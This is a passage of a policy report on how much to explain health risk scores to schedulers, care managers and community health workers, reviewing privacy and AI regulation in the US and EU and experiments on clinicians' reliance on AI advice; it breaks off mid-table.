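US privacy law is another reason to show schedulers less. The "minimum necessary" standard in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires organisations such as hospitals and insurers to take reasonable steps to limit the patient information they use, request or disclose to what the purpose requires. *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, explains that each organisation must decide which groups of staff need access, what kinds of information they need and under what conditions. If a group needs the whole medical record, the organisation's policy must say so and justify it.

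The organisation therefore has to decide what a scheduler's screen should show before staff open the contact list. If the software shows everyone the same reasons, the vendor makes that decision instead.

The minimum necessary standard does not apply when one health care provider discloses information to another for treatment. It does apply when an organisation uses information internally for treatment, but the organisation has "substantial discretion" over how to apply it, according to HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care*. Where appropriate, the organisation may give staff access to entire records for treatment. The standard therefore does not by itself prohibit a scheduler from seeing a diagnosis. Whether a scheduler counts as a "health care professional" is a separate legal question about the software.

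The standard also exempts disclosures to the patient, so a caller should not cite it as a reason for refusing to explain the call. The caller can offer to connect the patient to someone who has the record and can discuss it. The standard also does not justify withholding information that staff need for their job, such as a patient's need for an interpreter. The main HHS guidance, last revised in 2003, does not mention risk scores, but it would be sensible to treat a score attached to a patient's name as protected information.

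### Predictions that could harm the patient

Some predictions are too sensitive to give to call staff, even in a few words. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* found that most patients interviewed favoured using a model to identify suicide risk. Many of the reluctant patients had had bad experiences of mental health care, particularly treatment against their will. Some patients who had received outreach calls were a little surprised. The paper also cites a review which found that asking people about suicide may reduce suicidal thoughts rather than cause them.

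The main danger is therefore that the wrong person asks the patient about suicide, or that someone else overhears. A scheduler who reveals the prediction could leave a patient afraid of being locked up, with no clinician on the line. The veterans' programme avoids this by having clinicians contact patients. If a scheduler has to book the appointment, the screen can show only "Dr Ames would like to speak to you this week". The name of the list matters too, because anyone in the office can read "high suicide risk" at the top of a screen.

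Software might infer that a patient is pregnant from a test order and a stopped prescription. A voicemail about antenatal care could then reach a partner or parent she had not told. The prediction could also be wrong, or she might have miscarried. A clinician should ask her in private before anyone treats the prediction as a fact.

### When the prediction is a missed appointment

Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested schedulers' reminder calls in a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system that serves many disadvantaged patients. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) describes the design. A model estimated the risk that adult internal medicine patients would miss an appointment, and the trial included those with a risk of at least 15%. Between January and September 2022, schedulers phoned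 a random selection of these patients. If patients mentioned an obstacle, the schedulers offered help such as transport or a telehealth appointment.

The university reports that the calls improved attendance, especially among Black patients, with a 36% reduction in missed appointments for those who received a call compared with those who did not. This figure should be treated with caution because the announcement does not give the rates behind it or separate results for any other racial group. If the reduction is relative, a no-show rate of 40% would fall to about 26%, which is a very large effect for a phone call. Anyone planning a service should use the rates in the trial paper instead.

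The model did not use race. Tarabichi attributes the result to minority patients being more likely to answer the phone and to automatic reminders missing people without reliable internet access. All the patients in the trial were above the cut-off, so the trial tested the effect of a call rather than the value of the score. The announcement describes what schedulers could offer but not whether they saw the score or any reasons for it. The trial therefore cannot show whether an explanation would have improved their calls.

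Staff can easily read a label such as "likely to miss" as a judgment of a patient's character. If the cut-off is 15% and the model is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 patients who score at the cut-off will not miss their appointments. Even patients with much higher scores usually turn up. In one service that Laverty and colleagues studied, before the calls began, 32.4% of patients in the high-risk group missed their appointments, so about two in three did not.

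The reasons for missing an appointment often have little to do with the patient's reliability. *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a survey of 186 patients who had missed one. The most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing about the appointment. In *Nudging New York*, which analysed 53,149 visits at 11 community health facilities, the strongest predictor of a missed visit was whether the patient had an assigned regular provider, followed by how far ahead the clinic had booked the visit. The health service has more control over both of these factors than the patient does.

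A patient's history of missed visits predicts less than staff might think. *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care* compared that history with a model using 46 pieces of data. The history alone ranked a missed visit as higher risk than an attended one 64% of the time, compared with 90% for the model. The patients were children, who usually depend on an adult to bring them, so a record of missed visits is a poor measure of their character.

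The model can also be wrong more often for some groups. At the Texas clinics, Agovi and colleagues found that the Epic score overestimated missed appointments by 27% on average for non-Hispanic patients who were neither Black nor White or whose race was not recorded. It ranked these patients correctly only 53% of the time, which is little better than chance, so a scheduler who treated the score as a verdict would be judging them almost at random.

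Staff may also apply their own judgment to the list. All three observers in the English trust noticed that some callers seemed to skip patients whose names were not obviously British, and some staff openly avoided patients who did not speak English as a first language. Nobody recorded these overrides. They could have deprived patients of the interpreters the calls were meant to offer, which is the opposite of what the Cleveland team wanted.

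Clinics can also use the score to double-book, which means giving two patients the same slot because one is expected not to come. Clinics commonly use past no-show rates from their record systems for this, according to *Bringing Precision to Pediatric Care*. If two patients each have a 30% risk of missing and their decisions are independent, both will come and have to share the slot 49% of the time. The slot will be empty 9% of the time, compared with 30% if only one of them were booked. Patients who wait an hour for a rushed visit may be less willing to come back, and another missed visit would raise their scores.

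A call could help a patient who did not know about her appointment, but double-booking her slot would not. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and Liu, 2026) recommends safeguards so that predictions increase support instead of restricting access. One safeguard would be to stop using a score for double-booking once the patient has confirmed, because the score does not reflect what she has just told the scheduler.

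Showing schedulers a few reasons for a no-show risk score can help them without revealing anything sensitive. The label "High no-show risk" suggests only that the patient may be a nuisance, but a scheduler who sees "Booked 11 weeks ago; no reply to the text reminder" can start by asking whether the date still suits her.

### What community health workers do with AI and advice

India has more than a million Accredited Social Health Activists (ASHAs), women who serve their own villages after two to four weeks of training. An Indian maternal-health programme makes calls from a ranked list, but the main studies of how ASHAs understand AI involve other tools.

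Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, in *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), interviewed community health workers in rural India who had tried a prototype that predicted jaundice in newborn babies and explained its predictions. The workers saw benefits in the explanations, including the chance to learn new skills and greater trust from patients. But according to *We Are Tired of Explaining* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026), the study found that workers widely misinterpreted even simple visual explanations. The 2026 paper adds that in earlier research ASHAs, who are community health workers in India, often thought AI could not be wrong. There is therefore a risk that an explanation could make a patient trust a worker who has misunderstood it.

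*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) found that ASHAs' over-reliance on a chatbot was greatest when the advice they had learned in training conflicted with what a family could manage, for example because of distance or pressure from relatives. Outreach callers face similar conflicts, such as when a patient should come in on Tuesday but has nobody to look after her children. Callers may be most swayed by a confident on-screen instruction in these cases, when they most need to listen to the patient.

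Sehgal and colleagues studied these conversations by having 20 ASHAs take an unannounced call from an actor posing as a woman who wanted family planning advice. In one scenario, the caller had four daughters and feared having no son to support her in old age. One ASHA repeatedly stressed the risk of another pregnancy, a risk the caller had already accepted. Another caller asked how to persuade her husband and mother-in-law. The ASHA promised "We will explain", then asked whether there was any other problem.

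Workers who knew the facts did not always give good advice. One ASHA twice told a woman with a nine-month-old baby that becoming pregnant again would do no harm, but correctly described the risks in an interview afterwards. The study was small, a surprise call from a stranger differs from a visit to a neighbour, and none of the calls came from a risk list. Still, the findings suggest that giving callers more facts about a patient would not teach them to respond to what the patient says. Practice might help more, and Sehgal and colleagues propose rehearsing with an AI that plays the patient.

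Another ASHA admitted that she knew little about a contraceptive pill, then went back to recommending condoms. She needed someone who could answer the question. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for ASHAs that involves nurses in answering their questions. Outreach callers could have a simpler version, such as a button for requesting that a nurse ring the patient back the same day.

### Would a list and a script be enough?

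Some managers may think these staff need only a list and a script, and there are good reasons for that view. This approach protects privacy and keeps calls short, and the Indian studies give little reason to expect callers to interpret a risk score correctly. It mostly works in the widow's case. If her three emergency visits belonged to another patient with the same name, the scheduler would not notice, but Nurse Reed would find out when she asked about them.

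Giving callers only a script works less well when nobody reviews the call afterward. Suppose a patient navigator rings a man about an overdue colonoscopy, and he says he had one last month at another hospital. A navigator with only a script can repeat that he is overdue, but one who can also see "abnormal stool test in May; no colonoscopy on record" can ask where he had it and request the report. Although this is clinical information, it is part of the minimum the navigator needs because the call can't succeed without it.

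A script also fails when someone other than the patient answers. One caller in the English trust reached a receptionist, searched online for the organisation's name and found it was a care home. The patient then came to the phone and confirmed the appointment, but the caller was visibly frustrated because staff were not allowed to speak to patients in care homes. A line on the screen with where the patient lived and whom to contact would have prevented this.

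Callers therefore need more than a script but much less explanation than a doctor does. It is reasonable to show them a fact if they need it to do the task or if the patient could correct it during the call. Each fact should appear with its date, provided that a clinician has agreed that the caller may mention it. If the patient disputes a fact, the caller should be free to leave the script and report the error.

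## What the law requires to be explained

Laws on medical algorithms mostly give rights to the hospitals that buy the algorithms and the patients they score, and rarely require anyone to explain a risk score to the nurse or scheduler who acts on it. Each law also defines differently which software it covers, so software that produces a contact list can fall under a nondiscrimination rule but not under the law on medical devices.

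| Rule | Who must explain what to whom | Does it cover a contact list? |
|---|---|---|
| US certification rule HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | The developer describes its predictive tool to selected users | Yes, if the developer supplies the tool with certified record software |
| US device law, section 520(o)(1) | Nobody has to explain, but some software avoids device regulation only if a health professional can review its reasons | Many lists count as administrative support, which needs no explanation |
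| US nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Nobody has to explain, but the health service must look for tools that could discriminate | Probably for care management, but not for ordinary scheduling |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | The developer instructs the health service, which trains the staff in charge and informs patients | Some lists, mostly from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The health service explains a decision to the person it affects | Some of the same lists, if the decision has serious effects |
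| EU data protection law (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | The health service explains the logic of an automated decision to a patient who asks | Only if the score in practice decides something important |

### The American label for predictive tools

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, sets the standards for certified electronic record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but providers need certified software to take part in a programme that affects their Medicare payments (National Law Review, 2026). In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having a certified record system, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC can therefore reach most of the market by changing its standards.

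HTI-1, the first in a series of rules on health data, technology and interoperability, was published in January 2024. From January 2025, it required certified software to offer 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool that the software's developer supplied with it. These covered who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients and users, and the uses its developer warned against. Others covered the training data, whether the tool used characteristics such as race or sex, how accurate and fair it was, and who would monitor it. Developers also had to analyse and reduce the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

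Developers had to write the descriptions in plain language and let "a limited set of identified users" see and change them, according to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability Focuses on AI*. A hospital could therefore comply without showing the card to every care manager. A developer could also state that it had no information on some items, including tests on outside data and accuracy on the hospital's own patients, which a manager most needs to know.

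HTI-1 set no minimum standard of accuracy. A tool that ranked patients little better than chance could meet the rule if its poor accuracy was listed on its card. The rule also did not require explanations of individual patients' scores, so it gave a nurse no right to learn why the widow in the invented example had a score of 24%.

ONC's rule covered many contact lists. ONC refused requests to limit it to clinical decisions, because algorithms for tasks such as scheduling can also affect care. It cited the 2019 study of the algorithm that predicted cost, along with research on racial bias in overbooking. Its examples of decision support included patient lists and reminder messages.

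The 31 items were required only for tools that had learned from past data. They were not required for a points score with weights chosen by nurses and analysts, or for a rule that lists everyone with an abnormal stool test and no colonoscopy. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the requirement also covered only tools supplied as part of certified software, so it did not apply to a company that sold its scores separately to an insurer.

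### Why ONC withdrew it

In December 2025, within a year of the requirement taking effect, ONC proposed to drop it. ONC published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. From 28 December, the rule removes the source attributes and the risk-management duty. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the rule as a way to give developers more time for their customers' needs and to increase competition.

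In the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), ONC gave more specific reasons. Developers had told it that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed any of it, or that the requirement had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

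This is weak evidence that the cards were useless. The developers' trade association made the statement in an April 2025 letter, less than four months after the duty began, and its members had to pay for the cards. Hospitals and vendors would normally hold the records of who opened a card, so we can infer little about use from the lack of public evidence. A hospital committee that rejected a tool after reading its card would have had no particular reason to announce it.

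When ONC issued HTI-1, it estimated that better choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years. Its other example of a benefit was fewer hospital admissions of the kind that good outpatient care can prevent, which is close to the purpose of many outreach programmes. In 2025, ONC said it had found no research showing that the cards improved how organisations evaluated or used AI. But the cards had existed for less than a year, and a hospital would need time to choose a different tool, use it and measure the results.

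A fairer complaint was that developers of certified software had to produce cards while other companies selling similar tools did not. That could equally justify extending the requirement to everyone, but ONC said it lacked the legal power to treat all similar technologies alike. It also wanted to comply with a January 2025 executive order on removing barriers to AI development.

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed the repeal. HTI-1 required only that selected users be able to open the cards, which supports the argument that the cards were mainly for hospital committees rather than for bedside use. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels and argued that they could reveal whether a tool was likely to give biased results. ONC had anticipated part of this objection when it wrote that it had been wrong to assume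 the information would help organisations decide whether to use a tool. The objectors' case would be stronger with figures on how many committees had consulted a card and changed their decision.

The repeal moves work from developers to hospitals. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians raised the same objection, and that ONC may return to AI oversight in a later rule. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, gives an official estimate of $1.5 billion in savings, but that covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 unrelated criteria. Hospitals are unlikely to get lower prices in return, because ONC assumes that developers will spend the savings on innovation instead of passing them directly to customers, according to Legal 500's article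 on the final rule's requirements.

Certified software must still let users give feedback on decision support, but the National Law Review explains that this requirement applies to "evidence-based" interventions, which follow fixed rules. A buyer could easily assume that it also covers predictive lists. A hospital that wants care managers to record why they disagree with a predictive list has to ask the vendor for that feature, as it now must for the information on the card.

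### When a list counts as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software intended to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device. Two of these exclusions, both in section 520(o)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, matter for outreach.

The exclusion for administrative support covers software that helps a health care facility with tasks such as appointment scheduling and "population health management". It also lists "analysis of historical claims data to predict future utilization or cost-effectiveness", which nearly describes the algorithm in the 2019 study. Software does not have to explain anything to qualify for the exclusion.

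The exclusion for clinical decision support has stricter conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as a heart tracing. It must display or analyse medical information and support a health care professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely mainly on them when deciding about a patient.

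Most contact lists fit the administrative exclusion better. A list of people likely to miss an appointment helps staff manage the schedule, and a list of people likely to need expensive care helps a clinic plan its care management programme. The exclusion most useful to outreach vendors therefore gives them no legal reason to explain their scores. It less clearly covers insurers, because it refers to the administrative support of a "health care facility", and an insurer may not be one.

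A tool that produces a list of names is not always administrative, though. Suppose software searches records for patients who probably have undiagnosed heart failure and recommends a test and a drug for each of them. It is meant to influence diagnosis and treatment, so the vendor would probably need the decision-support exclusion or the FDA's permission to sell it. A commercial version of the veterans' suicide list would be harder to classify, because it selects people for contact but also prompts clinicians to reconsider the patients' treatment.

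The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software that gave a risk score for a specific disease as a device. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that offers only one recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. However, the guidance does not bind the courts or the FDA, and an unplanned admission for any cause is not a specific disease. A vendor with a general admission score would therefore still do better to rely on the administrative exclusion.

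For vendors that do rely on independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the intended patients, the data the software needs, how the algorithm works and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the software show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unusual data. These recommendations go beyond a list of reasons, covering both the tool in general and the individual patient.

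Some explanations that vendors commonly offer might not meet the condition. A nurse cannot check "emergency visits +14" against the record. If she reviews the if-then rules for asthma patients or a language model's summary of the notes, she is not reviewing the basis the software used for the score.

The decision-support exclusion may not cover risk scores shown to non-clinical staff, because it applies only to recommendations made to a health care professional. The FDA does not extend it to software that advises patients or their carers. The law does not define "health care professional", but a scheduler with no licence to make clinical judgments is unlikely to qualify, even if the score is clearly explained.

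This does not matter for most outreach calls. "Offer a 30-minute call with Nurse Reed" is an administrative instruction, and software that produces it is not a device merely because a scheduler reads it. But if the scheduler read on the screen that the widow's heart failure was getting worse and that she should take more water tablets, that would be treatment advice, and the vendor could rely on neither exclusion. Having a nurse review the medical reasons first and giving the scheduler only the task would avoid the legal problem and protect the patient.

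### The duty to look for discrimination

The US nondiscrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to hospitals, clinics, insurers and others that receive federal health funding. It bars them from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools whose inputs measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk that using these tools leads to discrimination.

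The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decision-making, whether or not it is automated, so it can include points scores and simple rules that HTI-1's 31 items do not cover. When the government issued the rule, it explained that clinical decision-making includes predicting risk and allocating resources, a description that fits a care management list well. It also gave patient scheduling as an example of a use outside the rule, so a list for reminder calls is probably not covered. Other civil rights law still applies, however, if staff skip patients with foreign names.

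This rule does not require anyone to explain a score to the staff who call patients or to the patients themselves. But a health service cannot look for sensitive inputs without knowing what the inputs are, and HTI-1 made many vendors disclose them. After 28 December, the certification rules will no longer require the developer of a hospital's record software to tell the hospital what the inputs are, but the hospital will still have to find out.

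The 2019 case shows a weakness in the rule. The algorithm did not use race, so a search for racial inputs would have found nothing. It did use age and sex, so the hospital would have had to examine it, but a narrow check for age or sex discrimination could have missed the harm to Black patients. Comparing how ill different groups were at the same score would have revealed that harm. The general ban on discrimination applies whatever the inputs are, but the rule does not specifically require this comparison.

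The rule has so far remained in force. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but not this section. ONC used the rule to justify HTI-5. Nonalgorithmic reports that ONC considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The article concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is the only federal safeguard left for the many decision-support tools that fall outside FDA review.

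However, enforcement may be weak. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that are neutral as written but harm one group more than another. An algorithm that predicts cost without using race falls into this category.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act would give staff more information than any of the US rules, but only for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to supply the health service with instructions, similar to a model card, that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups and how to interpret its results.

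Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results, decide not to follow it, and stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much. Under Article 26, the health service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A clinic would be unlikely to meet that standard if it assigned oversight to a doctor who has 40 names to approve and no time to open the records, or to a scheduler who isn't allowed to change the list.

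Article 26 also requires the health service to tell people when it uses certain high-risk systems to make, or help staff make, decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person can ask for an explanation if a decision based on such a system has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The health service must then explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

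Whether any of this applies to a contact list depends mostly on Annex III, which lists high-risk uses. These include systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public services, including health care. The list also covers the triage of emergency patients and risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but it does not mention outreach by name.

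A reminder list for a public hospital probably falls outside Annex III, because everyone on it already has an appointment. A score that decides who may join a publicly funded care programme is much closer to an evaluation of eligibility. A score that only suggests whom to call about the programme falls between the two, and its status could depend on whether unlisted patients have another way in. The score helps staff find candidates if a doctor can refer anyone, but it comes close to deciding who is eligible if only the top 200 can join.

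Private clinics that do not act for a public authority fall outside this entry, even if they use the same software. An insurer that uses a score only to offer support is not using it to set prices, though the insurer would need to keep the two uses separate.

The Act exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work, but it does not exempt systems that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict an individual's health or behaviour. Most risk scores do this, so those that are listed would stay in the high-risk category even if a vendor argued that producing a list for staff to review is preparatory.

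A tool can also be high-risk as a medical device. EU device law covers software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and most such software needs an independent assessment before sale. The AI Act treats AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk. A list that recommends heart failure treatment could therefore be high-risk even in a private clinic. Article 86 would not apply on that basis alone, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III.

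These duties are not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The right to an explanation in Article 86 depends on the same classification of high-risk uses, so patients probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

### When a reviewed list is an automated decision

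The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to patient data in the EU. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their personal data, which would normally include a risk score attached to their name. For automated decisions under Article 22, Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

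A hospital might argue that a contact list is not an automated decision because staff choose whom to call. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in general terms, but would not say which data it had used or how it had weighted them. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

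The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If the law covered only the bank's final step, the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

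For outreach, the question is therefore how much the staff's review changes the outcome. Practices in the Massachusetts network referred between 18% and 96% of the patients they assessed. These figures are American, but a European regulator might find a similar range. A practice that refers 18% is clearly making its own decisions, but one that refers 96% may have agreed with a good list after careful thought or approved it without reading it. European data protection authorities advise that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. Records of overrides and the reasons for them would help show that reviewers meet these conditions.

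That review does not cover the 19,800 patients who are not on the invented clinic's list. The score and the cut-off determine the outcome for these patients without any human judgment, however carefully the nurses review the listed names.

The remaining question is whether being left off the contact list significantly affects patients. Missing a reminder call probably does not, but missing a place on a care programme that costs thousands of dollars per patient might. The data protection authorities give decisions that affect access to health services as an example of a significant effect. However, the woman in the SCHUFA case had applied for a loan and been refused, while a patient left off the list has usually asked for nothing and can still see a doctor. The ruling concerned credit, so it is uncertain how far it extends to outreach.

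The answer matters because Article 22 is especially strict about health data. It allows automated decisions based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it requires safeguards in both cases. Few clinics could get explicit consent from 20,000 patients before ranking them, so clinics have a strong reason to make sure the score alone does not decide who is contacted, for example by letting doctors refer unlisted patients and checking a sample of people below the cut-off.

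If a list counts as an automated decision, a second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), shows what patients can expect to learn. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. When she asked how the check had worked, the scoring company cited trade secrets and refused to give her enough information.

In February 2025, the court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the company could tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

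The court also ruled that companies cannot use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. A hospital subject to this duty should therefore require the vendor by contract to supply the information.

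The court suggests a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the invented widow that her score would have been 6% without the repeated emergency visits, which she could understand without knowing any mathematics. The hospital should add that the figure describes only how the software calculates its score, because she might otherwise conclude that she should stay away from the emergency department.

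## Experiments on whether explanations help or mislead

Staff can like an explanation, understand it and still make a worse decision because of it. Researchers test for this by giving people the same cases with and without explanations and comparing their decisions. Most of the clinical experiments concern diagnosis, where participants have a full description of one patient and the researchers know the right answer. Outreach staff choose among hundreds of patients who are not present, so it is uncertain how far each result applies to their work.

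Many explanation tools are never tested with users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) searched five databases and narrowed 13,860 papers to 274 on healthcare applications. It excluded 84 of these because they had no evaluation with users and another 39 because they didn't evaluate the explanation itself. After further exclusions, 82 studies remained. The review describes how researchers evaluate explanations but doesn't estimate how much they help. It also leaves out 19 studies that used a simulated AI, a method that lets researchers control when the advice is wrong.

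### What the experiments measure

| Measure | What it records | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Decision accuracy | Share of decisions that are right | Whether people erred by following the tool or by ignoring it |
| Following correct advice | Share of correct advice that people accept | How they treat wrong advice |
| Rejecting wrong advice | Share of wrong advice that people turn down | How much good advice they turn down too |
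| Trust | Ratings, often from 1 to 7 | What people do |
| Weight of advice | How far people move their own estimate towards the tool's | Whether the tool's estimate is better than theirs |

Over-reliance means following the tool when it is wrong, so it is the opposite of the third measure. The last one has a formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

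If a nurse estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned admission at 20%, sees the tool's estimate of 40%, and changes hers to 34%, the weight of advice is (34 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20) = 0.7. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the tool, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its estimate. If her first estimate had also been 40%, the weight would be undefined.

A higher weight of advice is good only if the advice is right. The nurse's weight of advice is 0.7 whatever the true rate of hospital admission. If 38% of patients like this one are admitted, her estimate has moved from 18 points too low to 4 points too low. If 22% are, it has moved from 2 points too low to 12 points too high.

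A wrong risk score is also harder to identify than a wrong diagnosis. The invented widow's 24% can be right even if she stays out of hospital, as most patients with that score will. It would be wrong if the emergency visits behind it belonged to another patient, or if the tool's percentages were too high for everyone, as they were at UC Davis. Experiments mostly avoid this difficulty by asking about things that are either true or false.

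### Nurses accepted half of the wrong advice

Trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing what people do. For *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and nine physicians to judge 21 short fictional cases of common adult illnesses. Each case came with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. Ten of the recommendations were correct, and the researchers had deliberately made the other 11 wrong.

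Participants rejected 16.5% of the correct recommendations and accepted 50% of the wrong ones. Yet they rated their trust in the wrong ones about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, so they often seem to have sensed a problem and accepted the advice anyway.

For decisions to accept or reject, these rates combine into accuracy:

accuracy = (share of advice that is correct × share of correct advice accepted) + (share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

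In this experiment, that gives an overall accuracy of 0.476 × 0.835 + 0.524 × 0.50, or about 66%. If the AI had been right nine times in ten and participants had behaved in the same way, their accuracy would have been 80%, lower than the 90% they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI. Staff would probably adjust to a more accurate tool, but the example shows why an experiment's result depends on how often its designers make the AI wrong.

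The participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not check their qualifications. They counted 50 missing answers as rejections. All participants saw the same kind of advice, so the experiment cannot show whether advice helps more when it comes with reasons. Nurses who work from a contact list don't make diagnoses, so the 50% does not estimate how often they would call the wrong patient.

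The gap between trust and behaviour probably carries over to care managers, since other clinicians show it too. Barbu and colleagues cite a study of 223 dermatologists in which self-reported trust explained at most 24% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. Asking care managers how much they trust a new contact list will show little about how well they spot its mistakes.

### The planned experiment with care managers

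The experiment closest to outreach work is part of a 2019 research plan by Luo and colleagues on warnings for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They planned to recruit ten care managers at UW Medicine in Seattle and pay each $2,400 for about 40 hours' work. The patients would come from Intermountain Healthcare, so that no care manager would know the patients' outcomes.

In the first part, each care manager would see the records of 40 COPD patients and the model's prediction for each. She would write down whether to enrol the patient in care management and what help to offer. She would see the if-then rules that explained the prediction, and the actions linked to them, only after that. The researchers would ask whether the explanation changed her decision, whether it would improve the care plan, and how useful and trustworthy it was.

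The second part would be a stronger test because it doesn't rely on people to report whether they changed their minds. Five care managers, chosen at random, would see explanations, and the other five would not. The researchers would assign each of another 200 patients to one care manager from each group and compare how many patients the two groups enrolled.

However, all 600 patients were to be people who did use the hospital for COPD in the following year. A care manager who enrolled everyone would therefore make no mistakes, and an explanation that made her less critical would seem to improve her decisions. False alarms are common on real lists. *Automating Construction of Machine Learning Models With Clinical Big Data* (Luo, Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical asthma model for which 78% of the patients in the high-risk group did not use the hospital in the next year. An experiment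 without such patients cannot show whether explanations help care managers leave them out.

The experiment was also small. Decisions by the same care manager tend to be similar, so the researchers estimated that the 400 decisions in the second part would be equivalent to about 74 independent ones. They calculated that this would be enough to detect a 9.7% rise in the odds of enrolment, which looks far too optimistic. If care managers without explanations enrolled half of their patients, a rise of that size would increase the share to only 52.3%. With about 37 independent decisions in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 30 percentage points or more.

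The plan contains no results. Luo and colleagues expected to finish the study in 2025, so anyone citing it in support of explanations should look for a later paper and check whether the researchers added patients who stayed out of hospital.

### Heatmaps that did not expose a biased model

Regulators have suggested that explanations could protect clinicians from a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or COPD was the cause.

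Clinicians first judged two cases each without AI, and their average accuracy was 73.0%. They then judged six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmap explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

One of the biased models in Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which are common in old age and irrelevant to pneumonia. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction.

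| | Change in accuracy with the prediction alone | Change with the prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
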